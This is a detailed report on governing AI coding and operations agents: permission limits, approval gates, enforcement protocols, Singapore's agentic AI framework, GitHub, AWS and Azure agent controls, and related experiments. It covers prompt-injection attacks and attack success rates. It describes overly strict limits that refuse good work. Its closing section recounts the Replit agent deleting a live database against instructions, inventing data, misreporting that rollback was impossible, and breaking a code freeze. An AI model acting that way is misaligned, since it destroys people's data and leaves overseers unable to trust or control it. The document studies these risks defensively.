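For contractors' work, the guide says that accountability runs through government officials such as contracting officers and programme managers, and that approval should follow the same chain. This keeps the decision with people who have the authority to make it, but they may understand the code less well than the developer working with the agent.

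### Rules that a program can enforce

Writing a rule in a persona file does not ensure that it is enforced. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language to address this. A team describes how it works in a file called a protocol, and a program called the engine runs the work accordingly.

A protocol divides the work into modes, each with its own tools. In the paper's main example, agents in producer mode can edit and test code but can't merge it, while those in reviewer mode can merge code but can't edit it. A human is in charge of each mode, and only a human can start the next one. One person may be in charge of both modes, though according to the paper the separation of duties is then only nominal.

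The protocol also names validators, which check the work and return a pass, a warning or a blocker. The engine then does the following:

1. If enough validators pass a task, it issues a token that allows the task to run once.
2. If too few pass it but none returns a blocker, it sends the task back for repair, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If any validator returns a blocker, or the repairs run out, it stops and refers the task to a human. No agent can override this.

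Before any work starts, the program rejects a protocol if two modes share a tool or if a task has no validator. Prifti and colleagues proved that no task can then run without passing validation first, and checked the core of the proof by computer. The proof assumes that agents can't forge tokens, reach tools outside their mode or bypass the engine. The program checks for shared tools by comparing lists, so in practice a "test" tool that can run any command might also merge code. The proof doesn't cover whether the validators are right or the protocol is sensible.

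Several validators help less if they make the same mistakes, as with Cursor's reviewers. If each of *n* validators has a chance *p* of missing a fault, and they all have the same blind spot in a share *r* of checks, the chance that all of them miss the fault is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*pⁿ*. For three validators that each miss one fault in five, having the same blind spot in 30% of checks raises this chance from one in 125 to about one in 15.

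The paper applies this to a process with five stages, each with a 10% chance of introducing a fault. With those three validators, and repairs that fail one time in ten, about 8% of runs go wrong, compared with 45% without enforcement. By the paper's formulas, roughly 3% of runs would release a hidden fault and 5% would stop for a human. Stopping visibly instead of releasing a hidden fault is a real advantage, but the comparison favours the language because it assumes that a team without enforcement catches no faults.

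In simulation, a stricter voting rule blocked more bad tasks but also refused more good ones. With three validators that were right only half the time, requiring all of them to agree let through 1.6% of bad tasks and refused 87.6% of good ones. Accepting any single pass let through 10.5% of bad tasks and refused 52.5% of good ones. In another simulation, one faulty validator that always returned a blocker stopped all the work, whatever the voting rule. Enforcing the rules added 33 milliseconds per task, about 1% of a three-second model call, not counting the time the validators' own models would take.

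Prifti and colleagues also tested one part of the system on SWE-bench. One group of agents received only a description of the fault. A second group also received written advice to make the smallest change that would fix it. A third group worked under a protocol that allowed up to four attempts, in which a validator sent back changes that were too large. Over four runs of 94 to 191 tasks, the advice alone made no significant difference. Agents with only the description solved 49% to 60% of the tasks, and those under the protocol solved 67% to 72%.

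The language itself may have contributed little to this gain. Agents using the same validator in an ordinary loop, without the protocol engine, solved 59.7% of 191 tasks, compared with 60.7% for the full system in the same round of scoring. The gain therefore came from checking and retrying. Part of it may have come from retrying alone, since no group received extra attempts without the validator's comments. The paper also reports that a cheap model under the protocol beat a stronger one without it, but the cheap model had already done better when both received only the description (59.6% against 50.0%).

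These results are a reason not to rely on persona files to improve an agent's work. They don't show how often agents break an outright ban, because the advice was about how to fix a fault. They also provide little evidence about the boundary between humans and agents, because no human took part and the researchers turned off the hard stops. They did so because the benchmark counts a stopped task as a failure. Prifti and colleagues recognise this limit and leave the value of human decisions to studies of real use.

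### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the harm an agent could do. It covers agents in any business, including agents that write software. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) describes it as guidance to organisations in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

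An organisation using the framework judges how bad a failure could be from the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change things and whether anyone can undo its actions. It judges how likely a failure is from the agent's freedom, the agent's exposure to outside material and the complexity of the task. The framework has no numbered scale. Human approval is most important for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making payments, and for unusual behaviour. A review of the finished code would miss the shop's agent sending orders to an outside service, but requiring approval would catch it if the system recognises the action and stops it in time.

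IMDA also spreads accountability more widely than the department does. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set the basic protections, and users must use them responsibly and report problems. The organisation remains accountable even when nobody approves an action. This deals with the gap at the department's level 5, although an organisation must still name the people responsible. It should also train approvers, give them short, clear requests, and regularly check whether their reviews still work.

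In May 2026, IMDA added more than ten case studies to its framework for agentic AI. Rajah & Tann, a law firm whose head of technology contributed to the update, summarises some of them in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks by default before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network. Users can approve some commands in advance, but the agent must still ask if monitoring flags one as suspicious. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, first limited coding agents to its own staff and low-risk systems, with no external tools. It built central logs and tested its defences before a wider release.

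Dayos, an automation company, sorts requests to its technical support agent into three tiers. The agent resets passwords by itself, proposes repairs of moderate risk for a human to approve, and can't change anyone's permissions. Like the department's levels, these limits depend on the task. But Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, which seems wrong. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will lock the impostor out but won't make them forget what they have already read. Rajah & Tann reports no failure rates for any of these systems, so the cases illustrate the framework without showing how well it works.

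IMDA gives more attention than the department to an agent's identity. It says each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and no user should be able to give an agent more access than the user has. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult in current systems when agents start other agents, as Cursor's planners do. These systems also tend to grant fixed permissions, while an agent may need different ones for each task. Fixed permissions are a problem for the department's scale too. If the shop's agent finishes a library update at level 4 and moves to the payment code at level 0, it may still hold the credentials for the first task, and only its instructions would stop it from using them.

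## Agents in delivery pipelines and on call

A delivery pipeline is the automated series of builds, tests and deployments that turns a finished patch into a running service. If the service fails, an on-call engineer has to find and fix the cause. Companies now sell agents for both kinds of work. Unlike the agents that built Cursor's browser, these agents can affect customers within minutes, so their makers rely heavily on permissions and approval gates to limit them.

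### Acting within the rules and changing them

Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, distinguish data-plane authority, the power to act within one run of the pipeline, from control-plane authority, the power to change the rules for later releases. In the online shop, they might cover these actions:

| Data-plane authority | Control-plane authority |
|---|---|
| Write a patch for the discount function | Reduce the number of people who must approve a change |
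| Rerun a test that failed | Edit a workflow so that a failed test no longer stops a release |
| Open a pull request that repairs a broken build | Raise the error rate at which the pipeline rolls back a release |

*Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery* (Kagai, 2026) gives an example of such an error rate. A payment service sends 2% of its traffic to a new version for 15 minutes and rolls it back if more than 0.1% of payments fail. At 5,000 payments a minute, the new version handles 1,500, so two failures trigger a rollback. If an agent raised the limit to 1%, 15 payments could fail and the version could still go out to more customers. Unlike a bad patch, which affects one release, the new limit would also apply to every later release.

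Barnes and colleagues found no system that let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or workflow definitions without human approval. They looked at research prototypes that repair code and at products from companies such as GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google and Datadog. They picked illustrative examples instead of searching systematically, and relied partly on companies' own documentation, which may be incomplete. The finding is good evidence of common practice but can't rule out exceptions.

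Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is not among their examples but comes close to being one. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. According to Microsoft, the agent can run almost any command for Azure, the company's cloud-computing service, including one that grants access rights, and in autonomous mode it doesn't ask first. To grant access, it would need enough rights of its own, which an administrator would have to give it. Access rights aren't the same as a pipeline's approval gates, but they often determine who can pass or change those gates.

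Products released since May have mostly given agents more to do at existing gates, without letting them rewrite the rules. In September, GitHub let its reviewer agent approve pull requests if an administrator allows it. In December, NeuBird introduced an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who directs the response to an outage. A NeuBird executive claims in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) that the agent can find, build and roll out a security patch in seconds, a job that used to take one large company a week. The agent works "under customers' policies with their approvals and gates". No human can review a patch in seconds, so at that speed the approvals would have to be automatic or given in advance.

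Barnes and colleagues also found no product that used mathematical proof to keep agents within their limits. On 1 December, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began a preview of one called Greenlight. A company writes rules for its agents, and the service uses proof to check that the agents can't break them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). AWS offers this as a way to avoid constant human approval. Like the protocols of Prifti and colleagues, a proof can't show that the rules are the right ones. If the shop forbids only refunds above the price of the order, an agent could still refund every order in full.

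### GitHub's coding agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, can push to only one branch. When a developer assigns it an issue, that is usually a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/". If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it can push to that request's branch instead, which may contain a person's unfinished work. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the agent can't access any other repository.

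Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. This closes one route for prompt injection, but a developer may still assign the agent an issue that an outsider wrote. Before the agent finishes, it scans its code for security faults, exposed passwords and unsafe libraries, and Copilot code review, GitHub's reviewer agent, also checks the code. A company can turn off any of these checks.

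The developer who requested the work still can't approve it, but the second reviewer no longer has to be a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let the reviewer agent's approval count towards the required number. The option is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. New commits cancel the agent's approval, as they would a person's.

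The announcement doesn't specify whether this approval counts when Copilot also wrote the code. If it does, one developer could request a change and merge it without anyone else looking at it, even though the rule against approving one's own request would still apply.

Workflows, the automated jobs that run tests and other tasks, wait for a person's approval by default because GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. A workflow may have access to keys that the agent can't access. If the agent changed a test to send those keys to an outside address, running the test would leak them.

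But the wait also delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove the wait. GitHub advises a company's owners to tell those administrators in advance which setting they prefer. The company's protection against leaked keys may therefore depend on whether each repository's administrators follow the owners' preference.

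By default, the agent can access only GitHub and a list of common sources of software, such as the public libraries for major programming languages. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows reviewers the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Repository administrators can add addresses to the list or turn the firewall off, unless the organisation's owners have locked these settings.

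The firewall covers programs that the agent starts from its command line, but not outside tools connected to the agent or the steps that prepare its environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. The firewall works only inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, but under newer guidance companies can also run agents in a faster "cloud sandbox". A company that chooses the sandbox should check separately what limits network access there.

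Some files in a repository configure the agent, including its instructions and the outside tools it can use. An agent that edits these files in a pull request is proposing a change to its own limits, and a reviewer looking for coding errors might miss it. GitHub recommends a rule that requires specific teams to approve edits to these files. The rule seems essential for any repository where Copilot can approve pull requests, but the company using the repository has to set it up.

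### An operations agent during an incident

AWS sells an operations agent called Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. Suppose the shop's checkout stops working because it can't connect to the order database. A support ticket or monitoring alarm can start an investigation automatically, or an engineer can start one by hand. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent analyses performance measurements, logs, code changes and deployment history. It then reports a likely cause and proposes a plan to fix it.

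Sometimes the cause of a problem lies in a system that another team runs. A team's agent can then escalate the problem to a lead workspace that coordinates the wider investigation, while each team's agent keeps its own tools and access. An engineer who needs more help can pass the findings to AWS's support staff.

Until 25 August 2026, the agent could read a customer's systems but not change them. Engineers had to carry out its plans themselves or give them to another agent. In one arrangement that AWS describes, a coding agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, and a developer approves it before the pipeline deploys it. The operations agent can now also make some changes directly:

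1. The company creates a role with a set of permissions, which is the most the agent can ever do in its account.
2. During an incident, the agent proposes an exact operation, the resource it will change and the steps to reverse it.
3. The agent pauses and shows the engineer a request for approval. It resumes only when it receives a decision to approve or reject the operation.
4. If the engineer approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on that resource.
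5. The agent checks that the action is safe, carries it out and checks whether the problem has gone. AWS logs what it did.

The temporary credentials address the problem of fixed permissions, which IMDA and the Department of War's guide leave unsolved. Once an agent finishes one repair, it has no credentials left to use on the next. It also can't treat approval for one operation as permission for another.

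The standard role is much broader than the temporary credentials. It allows every kind of operation except those on most identity and access management services. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, considers this grant rather broad. But AWS issues credentials only for operations on a list it maintains. The agent also refuses to delete resources, alter permission boundaries or give a role to another service, which could widen its access indirectly. It refuses even if the role allows the operation and the engineer approves it. To delete something, an engineer has to use their own credentials.

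Takayama tested the agent on two faults from an AWS demonstration. In one, the rule that let an application connect to its database was missing. The agent planned to restore it, but AWS blocked the change because it wasn't on the list of allowed operations. In the other, part of the network had lost its route to the internet. After Takayama approved the fix, the agent added the route and the application recovered. The limits worked, but they also blocked a simple repair that seems to have been correct. Two prepared faults can't show how often the agent finds the right cause in a real system.

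There is little other evidence of how well such agents perform. AWS reports that one customer, the online university WGU, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. This is a vendor's figure for a single incident, and the time saved depends on that estimate. Barnes and colleagues found no standard benchmark for agents in delivery pipelines. They recommend measuring how often people override an agent, how often it breaks its limits and how many new faults it causes, as well as how many it repairs.

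### When the agent and the engineer disagree

Engineers have the final say over direct changes by AWS's agent. They can reject a proposal and repair the system another way, but they can't make the agent do something AWS forbids. It is less clear who has the final say with Azure SRE Agent, which has a review mode and an autonomous mode.

Microsoft illustrates the review mode with an invented example, in which an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use in a service. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has risen for two hours to 94%. It also finds that there were no recent deployments and that a restart fixed a similar problem earlier. It therefore proposes restarting the service and posts buttons to approve or deny the proposal. After approval, the agent restarts the service and confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%.

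Microsoft presents this as something the agent handles while the engineer sleeps, but in review mode the agent can't restart anything until someone wakes up and approves. The acknowledgement could make it less likely that anyone wakes up, because many alerting systems stop calling people once an alert is acknowledged. If nobody sees the proposal, the service could run out of memory while the record shows that someone is dealing with it. Gas Town has a similar weakness, since acknowledging an escalation stops the reminders. A company that uses such an agent should test whether a request for approval wakes the engineer on call.

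That engineer may also lack the right to approve the repair, since Microsoft says only people with the agent's administrator role can. The engineer who best understands the fault might then have to wake an administrator or make the repair by hand.

In autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. If the engineer wants to leave the service running for ten minutes to find out what is using the memory, the agent may restart it first and remove the evidence. Barnes and colleagues warn that unclear authority between an agent and an on-call engineer can delay a repair or lead to conflicting actions, and they call for research into preventing this. Kagai proposes that people should always be able to stop an agent, in less than a second for systems that handle live payments. Kagai's paper presents a concept without a working system. A stop command also helps only if the engineer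 knows what the agent is about to do.

Users can also easily choose the wrong mode by accident. An Azure agent generally defaults to review mode, but its incident response plans default to autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends review for production incidents. This default does little harm at first because a new agent can only read data. Once an administrator gives the agent write access, it can make changes without asking for approval.

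In both modes, the agent can't run commands that delete or remove things, or any command for the store where Azure keeps passwords and keys. But blocking commands by name doesn't prevent all data loss. For example, if the agent could shorten how long the shop keeps its backups, the system might later delete them without the agent running a delete command. In review mode, the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure's infrastructure, so the agent can email customers without approval if the company has connected it to an email service.

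### How small grants of authority add up

Azure SRE Agent's history shows how an agent's authority can grow. According to Microsoft's July 2025 documentation, the agent needed approval for every action it took on a user's behalf. In October 2025, Microsoft promised in *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. In the 2026 documentation, autonomous mode is the default for incident plans.

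Microsoft now advises companies to start in review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to autonomous mode. This is better than granting autonomy at the start, but it may not provide much evidence. If the agent proposes ten restarts in that time and all ten work, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. Consistent approval also shows only that people agreed with the agent, and a tired engineer who approves everything would make it look ready for more autonomy.

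Barnes and colleagues worry that such grants may together move control of releases from people to agents, even though each one seems reasonable. In their example, an agent at first allowed only to write patches later gains permission to edit workflows or deployment thresholds.

The shop could reach a similar result with settings that already exist. At the start, people decide whether to run workflows on the agent's code, approve it, merge it and deploy it. The shop then makes five changes over a year:

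| Change | Reason at the time | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows run on the agent's code without approval | Developers want test results sooner | Approval, merging and deployment |
| Copilot code review checks the agent's pull requests automatically | Human reviewers have too much to read | Approval, merging and deployment |
| Copilot's approval counts, first for the help pages and then for all code | People nearly always agreed with its reviews | Merging and deployment |
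| A monitoring service approves deployments | Nobody has rejected one for months | Merging |
| An operations agent repairs faults in autonomous mode | Engineers want fewer calls at night | Merging |

The automatic checks in the second row have been possible since August 2026. The third row applies only if GitHub accepts Copilot's approval of code written by its own agent. By the end, agents write the code, review it and deal with the consequences if it fails, while one person clicks to merge code they may not have read.

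No agent in this sequence has control-plane authority, because human administrators made every change to the rules. An auditor who checked only whether agents could alter the approval gates would therefore find nothing wrong. Barnes and colleagues' distinction helps identify an especially dangerous kind of permission, but a company can also lose control of its releases by letting agents or programs make the decisions at each gate.

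Each reason may be sound on its own. An agent might well review code better than a person with sixty pull requests to read. But each reason depends on checks that later changes remove. The shop might let workflows run early because a human will approve the code afterwards, and let Copilot approve the code because a human will authorise the deployment. Once an automated service authorises deployments too, neither reason holds. Before granting each new permission, the shop should therefore ask which people still examine a change between the request and its release to customers, and whether they have time to do it properly.

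A fixed limit on the total effect of a release can also help, because it doesn't depend on the earlier gates. In Kagai's payment service, an agent can't send more than 5% of traffic to a new version without human review. If the shop adopted this limit, a faulty discount would reach at most about one customer in twenty before a person had to review it. The Department of War's guide similarly requires a human to authorise deployment at every level below 5. People could still remove either safeguard for the same kinds of reason.

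### How much authority organisations give agents

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, asked 18 senior practitioners how their organisations use AI to develop software. The interviews took place in March and April 2026, and the study appeared in September. Most of those interviewed were at least senior architects, and they worked in fields such as banking, defence, telecoms, government and business software. They reported different amounts of authority at different stages of the work:

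| Stage | Authority given to AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and documents | High in business software, more limited in safety-critical work | AI generates 22% of production code at a company that plans airline crews' schedules |
| Code review | High in some organisations | At an education technology company, AI models review code from other models |
| Modernising old systems | High in one organisation | Agents work out how old programs function and help to update them |
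| Architecture (the design of a whole system) | Low | The education technology company leaves it to people |
| AI features in finished products | Generally low in business software | A bank's assistant makes suggestions, and a person approves them |

The researchers grade an AI system's authority on five levels, from helping with small tasks under direct control to acting across several systems and organisations. No interviewee placed their organisation at the fifth level. People usually reviewed an AI system's output before it took effect, and in some cases the law or company policy required this. Many interviewees expected people to move towards monitoring AI and stepping in only when necessary.

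Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that problems arise when an organisation gives AI more authority than its checks, data protection, technical isolation and human oversight can support. If the controls are stronger than the agent's authority requires, work is slower, as at the bank, where people must approve what every AI system does. The bank's engineering lead described this as a deliberate choice to reduce risk.

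In a case described in one interview, engineers had given a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its earlier tests. In a controlled trial, the vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its automatic kill switch. Like the shop, the engineers had mistakenly relied on evidence about a system that had since changed, but they had kept a safeguard that worked without anyone's approval.

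A telecoms architect in the study argued that separate AI systems should write and check code, as developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work. Companies that let Copilot approve code from Copilot cloud agent should therefore ask how independent the two agents are.

The researchers chose the participants for variety, so the study can't show how common each arrangement is. It also relies on participants' accounts of their own organisations, and covers coding and architecture in more detail than deployment or on-call work. The interviews took place before AWS let its operations agent make changes and before Copilot could approve pull requests, so some organisations may now give agents more authority at these stages than the study found.

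## A test of limited against unlimited action in business software

Bosch and colleagues left it to others to test their idea that problems arise when an AI system has more authority than its controls can support. Sohail and Haider (2026) had already reported a small, similar experiment in April, using business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. They gave an AI assistant the same 25 requests with its safety layers on and with them off, and compared both versions with manual work.

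The experiment involved one assistant acting for one user, so it can't show how agents in a team affect each other. It is still relevant to teams because each member also acts through tools, and a worker that changes the wrong record does the same damage whether a person or a planner gave it the task. The limits sit between the model and its tools, so an operator could set separate limits for each worker.

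### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company has three clients named John, and an employee asks the assistant to change John's phone number. The model can't write to the database. It can only propose actions, and the application's developers write a typed action contract for each one. The contract specifies what the action does, what information it needs and in what form, who may use it, how to check the input, and which part of the application carries it out. The request then goes through these steps:

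1. The system works out which actions this employee may take and shows the model only those. In one trial, a user with restricted rights had three of the six actions, and the model never saw the other three.
2. The model chooses "update client" and fills in the form with a client and a phone number.
3. The system checks the employee's permission again and validates the form by the same rules it applies when people fill one in. If something is missing, the model gets a list of the missing fields.
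4. The search for "John" finds three clients. The system returns all three instead of picking one, and the assistant asks the employee which John to update.
5. If the action is sensitive, the system holds it until the employee confirms. In a request with several actions, the employee can also remove one of them.
6. The application makes the change through its own code, which checks the employee's rights and whether the record belongs to the right workspace.

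The first step applies least privilege, which works better than telling the model which tools to avoid. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found that explicitly listing the permitted tools and banning the rest still failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. Hiding the forbidden tools reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

### The results

| | Manual work | AI with safety layers off | AI with all limits |
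|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 25 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Average time for an ordinary action | 81 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 6 seconds |

The manual column is the least informative because Sohail and Haider took its times from published industry figures and describe no trials in which people did the 25 tasks. Their claim that the AI was 13 to 18 times as fast therefore compares the AI's measured times with those published figures.

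A task counted as complete if the application ended up in the right state. Sometimes that meant no change, as when a user without the necessary rights asked to delete a client. Judging by the rates for each type of task, eight of the 25 tasks required no change.

The assistant without safety layers still had some limits. Sohail and Haider turned off action filtering, validation and confirmation, but the application's own checks kept running. These checks stopped three unauthorised actions, for example, but not the two unsafe changes, which both affected the wrong record.

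### Why permission checks missed the wrong records

In one case the assistant added a note to the wrong client, and in the other it put incorrect data in the record of a client it had misidentified. A permission check only tests whether this user may edit this record. The employee may edit the records of all three Johns, the records are all in the right workspace, and the new phone number is valid, so every check correctly passes and the number goes into the wrong John's record. Only the employee knows which John they meant, so the system has to ask them, or at least show them the chosen record before changing it.

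Step 4 does this, but it can miss an ambiguous request because the contract accepts either a search term or a client's ID. If the model has already guessed which John to update and supplies his ID, only one record matches, so the system has no reason to ask. In the trials, the limited assistant asked for clarification in three of the four ambiguous cases, and the other version asked in one.

Whether an agent stops also depends on what its search shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations had that name. Thirty-six older agents went ahead with the cancellation in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations, 54% when it listed one but gave the total as two, and 79% when it showed only the first. Three of the newest Claude and GPT models never acted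 when the search listed or counted the second reservation, but acted in at least 93% of runs when it gave no sign of it. Sohail and Haider used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, so a current one might have avoided the two errors in their test. Even a current model, though, would have no reason to ask about a record if nothing suggested that it existed.

A stricter search can stop agents from changing the wrong customer's account. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a test of customer-service agents for an online retailer. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. They then made the search require a street address and return an account only if the address matched. When the customer was truthful and knew the address,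 the agents could no longer reach the wrong account. The agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name.

### Why the limited assistant completed more tasks

Sohail and Haider give much of the credit to clear error messages, which help a model correct itself. Their results suggest that these messages mostly saved time. Both versions eventually completed every task in which the request lacked some information, although in one example the version without limits took three rounds instead of one. The limited version's six extra completions came from three tasks with ambiguous names, two with several steps and one ordinary task.

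With the ambiguous names, the gain came from a person answering a question that the other version mostly didn't ask. This is a good reason for an assistant to ask, but it means the comparison is partly between an assistant with human help and one without it.

The tasks with several steps included creating a client and then an invoice for that client. Without the confirmation step, the assistant sent the actions in rapid succession, and all these tasks failed. Sohail and Haider think the pause for approval paced the work more reliably. A simpler possibility is that the invoice needed a client record that didn't exist yet. If so, a program that waited for each step to finish would work just as well without anyone's approval.

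*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides better evidence that blocking an action can help even when no person steps in. The study used a simulated airline whose software would cancel any booking, even if the airline's rules forbade it. After the researchers added four small programs that each checked proposed changes against one rule, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs found almost the same gain. A forbidden cancellation leaves the booking in the wrong state, so the task fails. Blocking it gives the agent a chance to do something else, and the explanation that comes with the refusal may help too.

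Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation rule, which made no mistakes in 161 refusals. The baggage rule was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. In a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own rules, extra checks did not improve results. A company should therefore test each limit separately, since a bad one can block good work.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, found that limiting action caused a much larger drop in completed tasks. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing the right Alex or moving the right meeting. Agents that had to act chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs and completed about 74% of the tasks. Under two stricter methods, which allowed an action only if the target was clear, agents made none of these errors but completed only 32% and 26% of the tasks.

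Part of the drop occurred because nobody in the test answered the agents' questions, so tasks that needed an answer couldn't be completed. The methods were also too cautious. The less strict one held back 68% of runs, although agents that simply acted were wrong in only about 26%. Limits are more likely to raise completion if they block actions that would have failed anyway and someone is available to answer questions.

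### What the code guarantees and what the trials estimate

Some of Sohail and Haider's limits don't depend on the model. If the system refuses to run an action for a user who lacks permission, the model can't take that action through the system, whatever it generates. The same is true when the system refuses access to records in another workspace. These guarantees hold only if the developers wrote the code and the permissions correctly, and inspecting the code is better evidence of this than the trials. The paper reports that each of these two limits worked in all three of its trials, which on its own would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

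Validation only ensures that a form meets the written rules. One contract had incomplete default values, and the system rejected five updates in a row before the developers fixed the contract.

Noticing an ambiguous name depends partly on the model, so reliability has to be measured in trials, and 25 trials give only a rough estimate. Zero unsafe changes in 25 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 11%. The difference between zero and two unsafe changes could easily be due to chance.

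The difference in completion is stronger evidence. If the limits made no difference and the trials were independent, a gap at least as large as 23 against 17 would appear about 7% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). But both versions had the same 25 tasks, and the results for each type of task imply that the limited assistant succeeded on six tasks where the other failed, and never the reverse. A test that accounts for this pairing gives a p of about 0.03. Neither figure deserves much weight, because each version tried each task only once and similar tasks may fail for the same reason.

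The choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. Sohail and Haider were testing their own system, and they deliberately included more difficult requests than an ordinary user would make. This is a sensible way to test safety measures, but it makes the totals a poor guide to everyday use. The limited assistant completed all six ordinary tasks, and the unlimited one completed five. The experiment also covered only one application with six kinds of action. Sohail and Haider switched off all three layers together, so they can't show how much each one contributed.

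### Progent's limits for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's limits on its current task. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. An ordinary program checks every action against the policy and blocks anything that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. The language model proposes a new policy, and a second program compares it with the old one. The program applies the new policy automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Otherwise, someone must approve it. If one of the messages contains a planted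 instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't do so unless someone approves a rule for sending email.

On two sets of simulated attacks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system automatically approved every broader policy to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of policy changes in the first set needed approval, so a person could realistically review that 6%. When a careful reviewer checked them, no attacks succeeded.

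*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses an earlier version of Progent, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, just as the guarantees of AWS's Greenlight depend on the company's rules.

The two systems have different weaknesses. When the employee asks to change John's phone number, the action for creating invoices is still available to Sohail and Haider's assistant, because the employee is allowed to create them. An instruction hidden in a client's notes might lead the assistant to try to create one, and only the confirmation step could prevent it. Sohail and Haider's 25 tasks included no such attack. Progent could block the invoice because the task doesn't need one. But if its policy allows updates to any client, the agent can still change the wrong John's number. Shi and colleagues acknowledge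 that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that is too broad, and that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the privileges the task requires.

Both systems can also miss violations that depend on facts the agent can't see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases of this kind, in which the user could have full permission to use the tool. The models broke the hidden rule in 90% to 98% of the cases.

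In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose contracts that mark files as editable, inspect-only, required or protected before a coding agent starts work. They tried the contracts with one agent on 40 maintenance tasks, and caution that this pilot doesn't establish that the contracts work in general.

Progent can apply one policy to a whole team or a separate policy to each agent. Shi and colleagues tested a single policy on a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Separate policies would fit distinct roles better, but *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warns that they don't fully address what happens when one agent relies on another's output. For example, if one worker looks up the wrong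 John and passes on his ID, the next worker finds only one matching record and has no reason to ask which John was meant.

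## Accidents in which agents destroyed live data

The two wrong changes in Sohail and Haider's test affected no real customers, but agents have done more serious damage to systems that businesses were using. In three of the best-known accidents, a single agent was working for one person or a few engineers, and its access let it delete something people depended on.

### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

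Replit's service lets people build software by telling an agent what they want, without writing code themselves. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an app for the community. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) gives this order of events:

- 12 July: Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours.
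- 18 July: He complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. The agent then deleted his database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission.
- 19 July: Lemkin reported that he had restored the database with Replit's rollback feature, which the agent had told him was impossible.
- 20 July: He tried to impose a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The agent broke it within seconds.

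The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used this one database for both testing and live operation. The database's only protection was instructions to the agent. These included a file requiring it to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, and, by SaaStr's count, eleven further warnings in capital letters.

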